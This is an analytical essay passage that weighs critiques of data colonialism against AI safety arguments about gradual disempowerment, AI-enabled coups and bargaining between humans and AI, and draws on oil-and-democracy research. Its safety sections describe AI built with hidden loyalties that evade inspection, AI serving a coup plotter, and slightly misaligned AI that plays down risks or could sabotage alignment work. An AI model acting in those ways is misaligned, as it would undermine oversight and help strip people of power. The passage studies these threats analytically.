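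Birhane also worries that imported technology may not suit the people who receive it. Her example is mammograms, which reduce deaths from breast cancer in rich countries. A study she cites found them ineffective at this in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. Self-examination and examination by a clinician serve these patients better. Even an AI system that read mammograms perfectly could therefore be a poor choice for the region.

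Birhane also argues that imports crowd out local products, citing a figure that Nigeria imports 90% of its software. The figure is weak evidence, because most countries import most of their software, and Nigerian programmers may gain more from cheap foreign tools than they lose to foreign competitors. She criticizes the business model of the largest companies, but does not reject AI, or even Western AI. She praises a model that a Kenyan researcher and her team built to detect disease in cassava plants.

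Michael Kwet locates the power in infrastructure. In *Digital colonialism* (2019), he uses the case of South Africa to argue that American multinationals control software, hardware and network connections, which lets them collect rent and carry out surveillance. He sees the United States as the colonising power. The telegraph in Matabeleland fits his account better than the Requerimiento does, because the owner of a network has power over the people who come to rely on it.

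Kwet wrote before the current AI boom, but his argument also applies to the models and chips that African banks and hospitals rent from American companies. Chinese open-weight models have since loosened American control over the software, but the United States still restricts exports of the chips.

In 2021, Couldry and Mejias objected that Kwet says little about Chinese companies and that what he describes could also be called ordinary surveillance-based capitalism in formerly colonised places. Critics soon made much the same objections to Couldry and Mejias's own theory.

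### "Data rich" countries

Karen Hao, an American journalist, brought these ideas to a much larger readership with *Empire of AI* (2025), her book about OpenAI and the AI industry. In an interview for the AI Now Institute ahead of India's 2026 AI summit, she compared AI companies to empires. She said they gather wealth and power by taking other people's land, labour, data and resources. In her view, they also control information by influencing what scientists find out about AI's abilities and limits, and they believe in a civilising mission, in which a "good empire" must control the technology before a bad one does.

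Hao describes fear of catastrophe as part of this mission. Companies warn that AI could go rogue and devastate humanity, and conclude that they should be in charge of it. She is right that this conclusion suits them. But whether AI could escape human control does not depend on who profits from the warning, and someone who believes the warning could just as well conclude that nobody should build AI.

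In the interview, Hao mainly criticises the habit of calling poorer countries "data rich". Governments use the phrase to attract partners. Hao sympathises with them, because a country without capital has little to offer in exchange for a say except its data, its minerals and its people. She blames colonialism for the lack of capital, but still thinks this is a bad bargain that gives richer countries even more power to set the agenda. Birhane had criticised the same phrase in 2020 for a different reason. She argued that talk of "mining" a "data rich continent" hides the people the data describes and the question of whether they agreed.

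Calling a country "data rich" is misleading even as a commercial claim, because it suggests the bargaining power of an oil producer, and a country that supplies data may have less. An oil producer can stop the next shipment if the buyer treats it badly. Data is easy to copy, so a ministry that hands over ten years of health records can't get them back and has less to bargain with afterwards. Buyers can also often use another country's data instead.

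Hao's favourite counterexample is Te Hiku Media, a Māori-language radio broadcaster in New Zealand. It built its own speech recognition tool to transcribe an archive of elders speaking te reo Māori, consulted the community throughout, and refused to give the recordings to large technology companies. Its leaders, Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones, say that colonisers took Māori land and tried to sell it back, and that companies are now doing the same with data.

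A community that keeps its recordings private may protect itself from companies, but it may also get worse AI from them. Arun notes that Kenyan workers labelled text to make ChatGPT less violent and racist in the world's dominant languages, while the model was unlikely to be proficient in their own. Te Hiku could accept the risk of worse AI because it had a valuable archive and the skill to build a tool, but many small language communities have neither.

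### Is "colonialism" the right word?

The historian Quinn Slobodian thinks that all this language has got out of hand. In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, he lists five recent books on technology with "empire" or "empires" in the title, and notes that Couldry and Mejias's 2018 article has over 2,000 citations. He prefers the new vocabulary to the one it replaced, in which critics compared phone users to pigeons in a psychologist's box, because it directs attention to power, land and energy. It can also rouse people to anger about real injustices. His complaint is that it does the work of polemic and not of analysis. ("Loose metaphor" is Couldry and Mejias's description of his position.)

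Slobodian starts from historians' definition of empires as large, expanding states that ruled different peoples by different rules. Companies often led the way, but governments usually followed and took over. Today's technology companies do not govern territory, and states can censor them, block them or make them obey. Poor governments already worried about powerful companies in the age of the transnational corporation, when they feared that the wrong policy would drive away American investors or bring on a military intervention. On this view, calling the situation an empire is harmless but explains nothing that "corporate power" would not.

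He then turns to the Requerimiento. He argues that people under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, whereas most people don't notice companies harvesting their data until a journalist or scholar tells them. To defend the comparison, a critic has to say that users have internalised their oppression, which is a contested idea.

This is a good objection to calling every phone user colonised. It does not work for the people who label data in Nairobi, one of whom independently compared their position to life under a British imperial company. Colonised people also did not always see what was coming. Lobengula's advisers, for example, rightly distrusted the telegraph but misunderstood its purpose.

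Slobodian also argues that users get something in return. Colonial trade was an exchange too, however unequal, and it depended on local middlemen, whom accounts of data colonialism mostly leave out. Phones give people films, music and company and save them time on errands, and he doubts that Couldry and Mejias can dismiss all of this as a "myth of convenience". If people enjoy the arrangement, they may not want anyone to liberate them from it. This refutes any claim that companies only take, but it leaves open whether the exchange is fair, since people can enjoy a service and still receive an unfairly small share of what it earns.

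Slobodian also points out that more than half of Americans have a stake in large technology companies through shares, pensions or other savings. They therefore profit from the harvesting of their own data, and he finds hardly any parallel for this in the history of empires. He rightly limits the argument to the Global North, since a data labeller in Kenya, for example, is unlikely to own Meta shares through a retirement account.

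These objections weaken the broadest versions of the theory most. Renata Ávila Pinto, who heads the Open Knowledge Foundation, holds one such version. In Hashemi's interview *Digital Colonialism* (2026), she says that digital colonialism has always been a matter of the one per cent against everyone else, rather than North against South, and that a small group in California is colonising Europeans too. Used this broadly, the word "colonialism" is no longer tied to any particular colonial history. The objections apply less to Birhane and Kwet because they write about places that Europeans did colonise.

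Couldry and Mejias replied on 1 December 2026. They concede Slobodian's point about capitalism but defend the continuity with colonialism, which they reduce to two principles: the drive to seize vast assets around the world for a small elite, and a way of thinking that justifies the seizure. AI developers treat almost everything that writers, artists and musicians have made as free training material, and their data centres consume land and natural resources on a large scale. Couldry and Mejias think this makes at least a strong first case for using the word "colonialism". They also call the distinction between empire and colonialism crucial. This distinction helps their case because much of Slobodian's argument concerns empire as a form of state.

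Couldry and Mejias give the history behind this reply in their 2021 article. Following historians such as Sven Beckert, they argue that slavery and the plantation were central to the rise of industrial capitalism, and that planters pioneered ways of managing workers that factories later used. Two other critics, Segura and Waisbord, object that data collection lacks the brutal violence of colonial rule. Couldry and Mejias accept that physical violence plays a smaller part, but reply that colonisers always used many methods, including law and science, and that throughout, a few people claimed the world's resources.

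The reply answers the charge that they have forgotten capitalism, but it is less successful in showing that "colonialism" is the right name for what companies do now. Their two principles leave out political rule, so an international mining company with good public relations would satisfy both. Colonial governments taxed, conscripted and imprisoned people who had no say in choosing them, and Meta cannot do that to its users. *Decolonising “Data Colonialism” Propositions for Investigating the Realpolitik of Today’s Networked Ecology* (Calzati, 2021) makes the related criticism that the theory gives colonialism a fixed essence and overlooks its material history.

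The historical argument is also weaker than it seems, because a practice with colonial origins is not necessarily colonial today. Marine insurance grew partly by covering slave ships, but a firm that insures a container ship now is not in the slave trade. To show that a present practice is colonial, a critic needs to trace how the past still shapes it.

### Colonial history and corporate power

Colonial history can sometimes help explain where technology companies send work. A theory of corporate power explains why Meta could impose terms on an outsourcing firm and then leave, but not why the work was in Nairobi. Low wages are only part of the answer, because many countries have them. Kenya and the Philippines also have many English-speaking workers, because Britain ruled one and the United States the other. This link is an inference, but specific connections like it give the colonial account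 explanatory value.

The colonial account also identifies a problem that competition law would not solve. If a court split Meta into five companies, all five might still sort Kenyan posts into categories devised in California. Arun prefers the term "corporate imperialism", which emphasizes companies and the international law they lobby for. *Beyond techno-feudalism* (Smyrnaios, 2026) proposes "digital imperialism". Neither term by itself draws attention to knowledge and classification as Quijano's concept does.

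Other cases fit colonial history badly. Venezuela became a major source of data labellers after its economy collapsed in the 2010s, almost two centuries after Spain had left. Hyperinflation explains the timing much better than the Spanish conquest. China fits even less well. It suffered at the hands of colonial powers, yet Couldry and Mejias now treat it as one of the two poles of data colonialism. Birhane describes an algorithmic invasion by the West, but one of her sources reports that Zimbabwe's government was getting its facial recognition technology from China. If Chinese companies behave as American ones do, their behaviour may owe more to profit and state power than to a European way of thinking.

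The colonial account also cannot measure the harm. It can describe how a company took data and who gained. But to show that people ended up poorer, a critic has to compare their situation with a realistic alternative, such as a local company, a fairer contract or no AI service at all, and none of these writers does this.

They also assume that people have something companies want. The Spanish wanted silver and workers to mine it, and AI developers have wanted text, images and cheap labelling. A developer whose systems can generate and check their own training material has less reason to take anything from a labeller in Nairobi, or to offer her anything. The theory of data colonialism describes how the powerful take from other people, but it covers much less of what happens to those people if the powerful stop needing anything from them.

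## Safety arguments about gradual disempowerment and power concentration

Safety writers begin with the case that the theory of data colonialism covers least well, in which powerful institutions no longer need most people. They make two main arguments about it. The argument about gradual disempowerment is meant to hold even if every AI system obeys its operator. The argument about AI-enabled coups is that a handful of people could seize a country because AI would do the work that now requires thousands of helpers. Both arguments concern AI that can do almost all human work, including physical work, and such AI does not yet exist.

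### Six claims about gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and states serve human interests fairly well at present.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thinking.
3. As a system comes to rely on AI instead of people, it will serve people less well.
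4. AI systems may win important roles because they pursue their targets more ruthlessly than people would, which makes the problem worse.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow. Rich companies, for example, influence governments.
6. People could therefore lose their influence little by little, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that a system serves people less well once it can run without them. If that is false, people could hand every job to AI without losing anything else. The argument's opening claim requires only that most people have something to lose, not that institutions are just. The usual evidence is that the world's population has grown greatly and that people on average live longer and are richer than their ancestors.

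### Why votes and purchases may not be enough

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish explicit from implicit control in *Position*, the conference version of their paper. People exercise explicit control on purpose, for instance when they vote a government out or stop buying a product. They can have implicit control without intending to. For example, a hospital cannot run without nurses, so its managers have to pay them, keep them reasonably safe and listen when they threaten to leave, even if no nurse thinks of herself as controlling the hospital.

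The argument gives more weight to implicit control because explicit control depends on it. An election removes a president only if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers accept the result. A tax inspector has no legal veto over government policy, but one ordered to ruin an opposition newspaper can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If software does the inspector's job, election law loses one of the things that gave it force, even if its text doesn't change. Legislators could write new rules to replace this protection, but they would first have to notice the loss of something nobody designed.

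Some legal scholars have more faith in politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, considers the objection that its proposals would speed up gradual disempowerment. It answers that "humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." This is true under current law, but it assumes that explicit control would keep working without implicit control behind it, which Kulveit and his co-authors doubt.

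### Wages and spending

In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies compete to build houses and make films because ordinary people have money to spend, and most people have money because an employer needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this connection between people's work and what companies produce. If wages shrink, companies will sell to whoever still has money, which may mean other companies and governments that want chips, power stations and weapons. GDP could keep growing quickly while a shrinking share of the economy makes things that ordinary people want.

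In one illustration of how the argument of Kulveit and colleagues could play out, disempowerment begins when a financial firm does well by letting AI trade for it and its competitors do the same. Later, a board overrules its AI's advice, and the company's share price plunges because the AI had the better strategy. The directors still have all their legal powers, but using them to overrule the AI has become too expensive.

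David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, answered a common objection to this in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The objection, based on comparative advantage, is that even if AI is better than people at everything, its supply is limited, so its owners gain by using it where its lead is greatest and paying people to do the rest. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks employing people could be more trouble than their work is worth. He argues that companies would not want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and that a hospital that lets a person operate will look reckless once AI is the better surgeon.

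Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks well-paid jobs may survive, but Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that Smith makes an exception for a world in which energy is the only limit on computing power. Starving people to run more AI could then be profitable.

Wages may give no early warning that AI is about to replace workers. In Korinek and Suh's economic scenarios, AI takes over the simpler tasks in a job first. Suppose a lawyer charges $100 an hour and needs ten hours to review a contract, so a review costs $1,000. If AI does nine of those hours' work for almost nothing, she can finish a review every hour. Even if competition pushes the price down to $200, she earns twice as much per hour as before. Once AI can also do the last hour's work for $2 of computing, no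 client has a reason to pay her more than $2 for it.

Wages in Korinek and Suh's model can also fall earlier, if automation outpaces the investment that keeps the remaining human work valuable. They may rise forever if there are always harder tasks that AI has not reached. Good wages today are therefore compatible with both a collapse and lasting prosperity, so they don't refute the argument. But this also means that it may not be possible to tell from wage data which outcome is coming until it is too late for the data to be useful.

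### Culture and the state

The argument about culture is the least familiar of the three, and Duvenaud credits Kulveit with it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud explains that groups with sufficiently harmful customs used to die out or fall under the control of groups with better ones. He mentions the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. The example is imperfect, because only the Cathars' spiritual elite had to be celibate, and a crusade and the Inquisition destroyed the movement. Wealth and a shared global culture have already weakened this process. AI could weaken it further, because AI systems can create ideas and pass them to one another, and an idea that is bad for people may not harm the systems that spread it.

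Duvenaud uses clickbait as a present-day example. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and its makers know it is poor, but anyone who makes something better loses views. Giving every video maker an obedient AI would not change what the market rewards, and would probably lead to more effective clickbait.

The state depends on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can generate revenue, fight wars and do administrative work, a government has less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and content. Safety writers often compare this to rentier states, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the general problem the intelligence curse. Politicians might also rely on AI systems to recommend, draft and interpret laws, and eventually approve decisions they do not understand.

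Duvenaud adds that mass unemployment could make democracy look dangerous to a government. If people's only income were a state payment, they could get richer only by pressing for a bigger one, and many would become full-time activists. Governments that gave in to each campaign would be unstable, and those that found ways to ignore their citizens would have an advantage. This part of the argument is speculative. In many countries, pensioners already live largely on state payments, vote in large numbers and defend their pensions fiercely, and democracy has survived. But most other adults in those countries work and pay taxes, so the example is only partly reassuring.

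### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking share of the economy and its decisions but may live better than they do now. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer reliably get what they need, for example because AI-run organisations outbid them for land and energy.

In Mohseni's model of a bargain between humanity and AI, people could maintain their standard of living while losing control of most resources. AI multiplies what people can do with a given amount of resources by some factor, *s*, so they would be as well off as before AI if they kept a share of 1/*s*. If AI makes resources twenty times as productive, that share is 5%. Humanity could lose the other 95% of the world's resources and be no poorer, though it would have little say over how they were used.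 With 4%, people would be worse off than before AI, even though the economy would be far more productive.

Relative disempowerment could become absolute because problems spread from one system to another. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying against the taxes that would support them. A government that depends on the company for revenue and software has reasons to listen. If AI also writes most of the news, voters may come to see the arrangement as normal. Attempts to fix one system can make people more dependent on another. For example, if a country replaces wages with state payments, everyone's income depends on the state's goodwill.

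People can also use the same connections to repair the damage. For example, voters who lose their jobs may elect a government that taxes AI companies heavily. The pessimistic view holds only if people lose the ability to make such repairs before they realise they need to. Kulveit and his co-authors show that this is plausible, but not that it is likely.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) contrasts decisive risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, with accumulative ones, in which smaller harms pile up. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her "perfect storm" of manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Together these harms wear down a society's ability to recover until it collapses. In gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and his co-authors describe it,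 institutions may instead work extremely well for purposes that are no longer human, so someone who watched only for crises could miss it.

### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Because a ruler can lose these people's support, some power stays with the rest of society.

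In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, Davidson gives the example of a military coup in Ghana, after which discontent was so widespread that the soldiers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. They had the weapons but could not run the country without cooperation. Elected leaders who gradually remove the limits on their own power, as happened in Venezuela, face a similar constraint. They must keep a coalition together, so they need justifications their supporters can accept, and some of the people who carry out their policies have moral standards of their own.

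AI that could replace these people would remove the constraint. Forethought's researchers give three reasons why this makes a coup more likely. Leaders could staff an institution with AI systems that are loyal to them personally, whereas human employees are loyal to many things, including the law. Someone involved in building AI could give it a hidden loyalty that inspectors fail to detect. And a small group could have far more capable AI than anyone else. Each danger makes the others worse. For example, a group with much better AI would find it easier to hide what it had built.

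The greatest worry about power concentration concerns armed forces. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president trying to seize power illegally would get little help from them. Nobody has settled whom a robot army would obey. Davidson thinks current law might allow its makers to build it to follow the president's instructions.

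A successful coup could also be much harder to reverse than past ones. In Forethought's scenario, a new ruler replaces even close allies with AI, which would remove the usual ways regimes weaken, such as strikes and defections. The regime might also survive the ruler's death, because AI systems could go on pursuing the ruler's goals. If one country were far ahead in AI, whoever took it over might gain effective control of the rest of the world.

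There is a lot of historical evidence that rulers need helpers. The prediction that AI will replace those helpers is much less certain, since it requires AI that exceeds the best human experts in several fields and robots that can do soldiers' work. In April 2025, Forethought's researchers called this plausible within five or ten years. Their worry about exclusive access also depends on how far ahead the leading developer is. Rival developers have so far caught up quickly, as the fall in AI prices shows. But competition between developers does little to stop a president from demanding loyal AI from all of them, and the researchers expect a serious risk even with several similar companies.

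### With and without a plotter

Forethought lists the people who might attempt a coup, including leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Gradual disempowerment has no comparable group to watch. A hospital that replaces a surgeon with AI, a board that follows its AI's advice and a minister who lets software draft a law may all be acting legally and with good intentions. Replacing the people involved with more honest ones would not change the incentives. The remedies therefore differ, because audits can expose a plot but cannot remove the pressure on companies to keep up with competitors.

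Both arguments still apply if engineers learn to make AI do what its operators want. A coup plotter would benefit from reliably obedient AI. In gradual disempowerment, each system can serve the company or ministry that runs it even if their combined effect benefits nobody. This agreement is important because many safety writers treat alignment as the main problem.

The two dangers could also occur in sequence. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he thinks the most likely outcome is some gradual disempowerment followed by a faster loss of power, such as a coup, once AI runs much of the military and people have little connection to the state. His paper concludes that people could end up equally powerless without a coup.

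In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls "very rough", Davidson describes a route between the two. The people who own capital and control AI let markets and competition take their course, and everyone else gradually loses influence. A few people end up holding power, as they would after a coup, but nobody seizes it, and the winners don't have to break the law or even want this outcome. Davidson finds this version much more convincing than one in which the winners lose power too.

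### Would people fight back?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that the slow scenarios leave out politics. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe many feedback loops that make things worse but none that slow the process down. People in these scenarios mostly watch as their society slides towards disaster, whereas historically people have tended to resist. The Luddites broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and demanded rules for its use. Jedlička adds that the workers AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may help them organise.

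Jedlička also argues that reactions depend on what people believe. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, whatever the state of its accounts. Likewise, whether AI really caused a round of layoffs may matter less than whom the public blames. He imagines two camps, one of people whose jobs and investments depend on AI and one of people who have lost work or independence to it. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the mere expectation of superhuman AI. Such a break could prevent superhuman AI from arriving.

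Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results across countries, because the European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies and public debate. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and his co-authors fear.

This is a strong case against a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that resistance would work. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Swing rioters did better, since threshing machines were slow to return to many districts, but farmers still needed those labourers for the harvest. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest that AI would make strikes much less effective and that AI-assisted police could contain a revolt. Jedlička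 treats their view of revolt as a gap in the scenario, but it would be fairer to call it a prediction, and he gives no evidence that it is wrong.

Differences between countries are also less reassuring if countries compete. Duvenaud expects countries that keep people involved in important decisions to fall behind those that don't. It is an open question whether they would fall so far behind that they had to stop doing so, and neither side has tried to measure this.

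The two positions partly overlap. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that AI will also help people see what is happening and coordinate, and that it is "not at all clear" whether this will outweigh the harmful pressures. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that a failed uprising might strengthen whoever is in charge. They still disagree about whether an uprising would come while people had the power to make it succeed.

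### Would owners of capital stay in control?

Davidson's main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is economic. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that some will still own companies, land and data centres. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to these owners. If AI systems do earn wages, their pay should fall to roughly the cost of running them, because companies can quickly make more of them. If it doesn't, governments can tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

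Davidson extends the point to culture and the state. He argues that AI may produce most films, news and music, but people with money will decide what sells. Those who fall for manipulative content will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who do well. On government, he finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose their power if their AI systems worked as intended. He guesses that extreme power concentration and a catastrophe from misaligned AI are each about ten times more likely than the disempowerment of all humans in a world where technical alignment is solved.

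Defenders of the gradual argument reply that people can keep formal title to something after losing control of it. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Shareholders could similarly receive dividends from companies they don't understand and can't direct. The comparison is imperfect because English kings lost their power through a civil war and a revolution, and knew it at the time. The defenders have a better answer on culture. What people want to buy depends partly on what they watch and read, so whoever produces most of the culture also influences the demand for it.

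Property rights also need someone to enforce them. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live comfortably on what they own as long as they and AI accept the same laws. Mohseni doubts that law or trade alone can guarantee this, and the bargaining model shows why. Suppose AI working alone can produce a fraction θ of what it produces with human help. If it gives people a share *x* of all resources in return for that help, it keeps 1 − *x*. The deal is worthwhile for AI only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ, so AI will never offer people as much as 1 − θ.

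In the earlier case, people need 5% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. They can secure that share through trade only while AI would lose more than 5% of its output without them, however productive it is in total. Once AI can do without people entirely, they can still get their 5% by threatening to do damage, but the damage has to exceed 5% of everything AI produces. As AI's output grows, any given amount of damage becomes a smaller part of it. Once people can no longer threaten enough damage, their welfare depends on whether the AI cares about them.

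The model assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, but new tasks that only people can do might keep appearing. Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI that gained nothing from people might also have little reason to harm them. However, it could still take the land and energy they need.

The model also applies to the owners Davidson describes. If AI remains an obedient tool, Mohseni says, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it, so the same calculation applies to a small group of owners and everyone else. Owners might be more generous than the AI in Mohseni's harshest case, which has an unlimited appetite for resources, because most people care at least a little about others and can consume only so much. But the majority would be relying on that generosity rather than on anything they could withhold.

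So the objection is persuasive about the owners but much weaker about everyone else. Davidson agrees, since he thinks the economic part of the argument points strongly towards a concentration of wealth. A data labeller in Nairobi who owns no shares would lose her influence in either case. The Nairobi example is an inference, because Davidson's notes do not discuss poorer countries.

### Would honest AI warn people in time?

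*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* relies heavily on the claim that people with trustworthy AI advisers should be able to see where they are heading, even if competition pushes in a bad direction. Davidson expects the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies to ask their AI systems about the future and learn that their current course ends in disaster. He argues that a group this small could agree to change course, especially since its members would deal with each other repeatedly and could punish anyone who broke the agreement. He also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to study it, whereas a coup may be over before anyone can respond. He therefore thinks most work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

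Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that good AI advice is the biggest reason for hope, but gave two reasons why it might fail. First, people can see a disaster coming and still be unable to prevent it, as when rival countries arm themselves in case of war and so make war more likely. Second, governments may not let citizens have AI that fully serves their interests. A state that rightly forbids AI to help terrorists could also forbid it to help organise a very effective protest. Officials would then have AI that did whatever they asked, while everyone else used a restricted version.

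His second reason bears directly on Davidson's case, in which only leaders need good advice. Leaders who received an honest warning would have strong reason to protect their own position but little reason to protect anyone else's. Honest AI could therefore prevent the disempowerment of humanity as a whole and still leave most people without power.

Davidson also questions whether losing control is always bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might make better decisions for them. Refusing to hand over control could then be a grave mistake. Safety writers generally accept that some such futures would be good. But a handover may be hard to reverse, so people would need to be confident about the AI's goals before they gave up the means of correcting it.

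He then makes the strongest opposing case he can. In this scenario, about twenty companies in several rival blocs make advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for particular customers. The AI doesn't fully share its users' goals, though it isn't plotting against anyone. People who let it pursue its own projects on the side get ahead and come to believe that this is fine. Most prefer AI that plays down the long-term risks, and take warnings from users of more truthful systems as an attack on their status. Sensible people keep some wealth for a while, but they must use the same flawed AI to keep up, and humanity's share of resources shrinks.

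Davidson finds this story more convincing than he expected. Its weakest point is that the AI has to stay slightly misaligned for years. Companies would use millions of fast AI researchers to improve alignment. He therefore expects AI either to become trustworthy or to be untrustworthy enough to sabotage that work, which would be a more familiar kind of catastrophe.

Mohseni gives a reason to doubt that trustworthy AI would stay trustworthy. If versions of an AI that keep more resources for themselves spread faster than versions that share them, alignment lasts only while someone reliably penalises those that keep more. Regulators could do this, as could developers who retire a bad model or customers who abandon it, but in Davidson's story the customers prefer the bad model.

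## Does being economically needed protect people?

Mohseni's bargaining model and the argument about coups both assume that people have historically had power over institutions because institutions needed them. Colonial history seems to contain many counterexamples. Spanish silver mines and Caribbean sugar plantations could not run without workers, which is why the owners used force on them.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to. Kulveit and colleagues grant that past societies seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They argue that because even these societies relied on people, people kept some influence, and systems that failed to meet their basic needs eventually collapsed. On this view, being needed limits how badly people can fare, and slavery shows only that they can fare very badly within that limit. To refute the safety argument, a critic would have to show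 that being needed sets no such limit, or that people do no worse once nobody needs them.

### Taxes, soldiers and votes

Much of the historical case for the safety view comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly. European rulers needed money and men for their wars, and many had to bargain with the people who could supply them. Kulveit and colleagues cite his 1990 book to argue that this reliance made states more responsive. They add that governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. They think the same pressure helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

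Tilly's book also describes a case where being needed did not protect people. Rulers bargained where wealth was concentrated in trading cities, because merchants could hide their money or move it. Russia had few such cities, and the tsars got soldiers and taxes by helping landlords tie peasants to the land. The tsars needed their peasants at least as much as the Dutch Republic needed its merchants, but the peasants had less bargaining power because they lived off land, which they could not move.

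Oil offers a partial test of the argument, because a government with enough oil can do without its people's taxes. Researchers on the Middle East developed the theory of the rentier state from the 1970s onwards to explain why rich oil exporters had not become democratic. In their account, a government that doesn't tax its people faces fewer demands for accountability, and it can use its oil money to buy support or fund the police. Not all specialists agree. John Waterbury found little evidence that taxation had ever led to demands for accountability in the Middle East. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, but not pressure for democracy.

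In 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extended this theory from oil to AI and from governments to companies, under the name "the intelligence curse". They argue that governments and companies invest in people mainly for a return in taxes, profits or political support, and that this return would disappear if AI produced most of the revenue. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for schools. They expect the effect to be worse than that of oil, partly because AI will not run out.

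Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. This indicator has limits, since Norway treats its people very well despite its oil revenue. They attribute this to the stable democracy and honest civil service that Norway had before it found oil.

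### Did oil make countries less democratic?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He tested whether fuel exports as a share of GDP predicted a country's democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10, after controlling for income, religion, the country's earlier score and whether it was one of the rich OECD countries. Oil lowered the score by about 1.5 points in a country as reliant on it as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995. The effect was largest in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new field that exported $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

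In Ross's comparison, exports of food and other farm goods did not make countries less democratic. Farming employs many people, so this fits the idea that the need for workers protects them. But money from farm exports also goes mostly to private owners rather than to the government, which could also explain the result, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

Comparisons between countries can also mislead, because Saudi Arabia may be undemocratic for reasons older than its oil. Ross reported in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, relied on this kind of comparison, using data from 1800 to 2006, and did not find that resource wealth made countries less democratic. Among 53 countries that depended on oil or minerals,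 they judged that resources might have harmed democracy in eight and helped it in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that oil countries had become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil had moved much further towards democracy. They also allowed for the possibility that oil's effect on democracy changed around 1980. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts. According to a study that Andersen and Ross cite, the governments' share of profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

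Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers, non-producers became democracies five times as often as producers.

The estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the year chosen for the change. If the change is dated to 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If it is dated to 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. Even among oil producers after 1984, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in scores. Andersen and Ross think their models understate the effect, but they admit they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change.

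Later work mostly supports a limited version of the claim. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied with region and institutions. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that a general curse exists, but find substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. Ross (2015) calls the evidence on that point robust.

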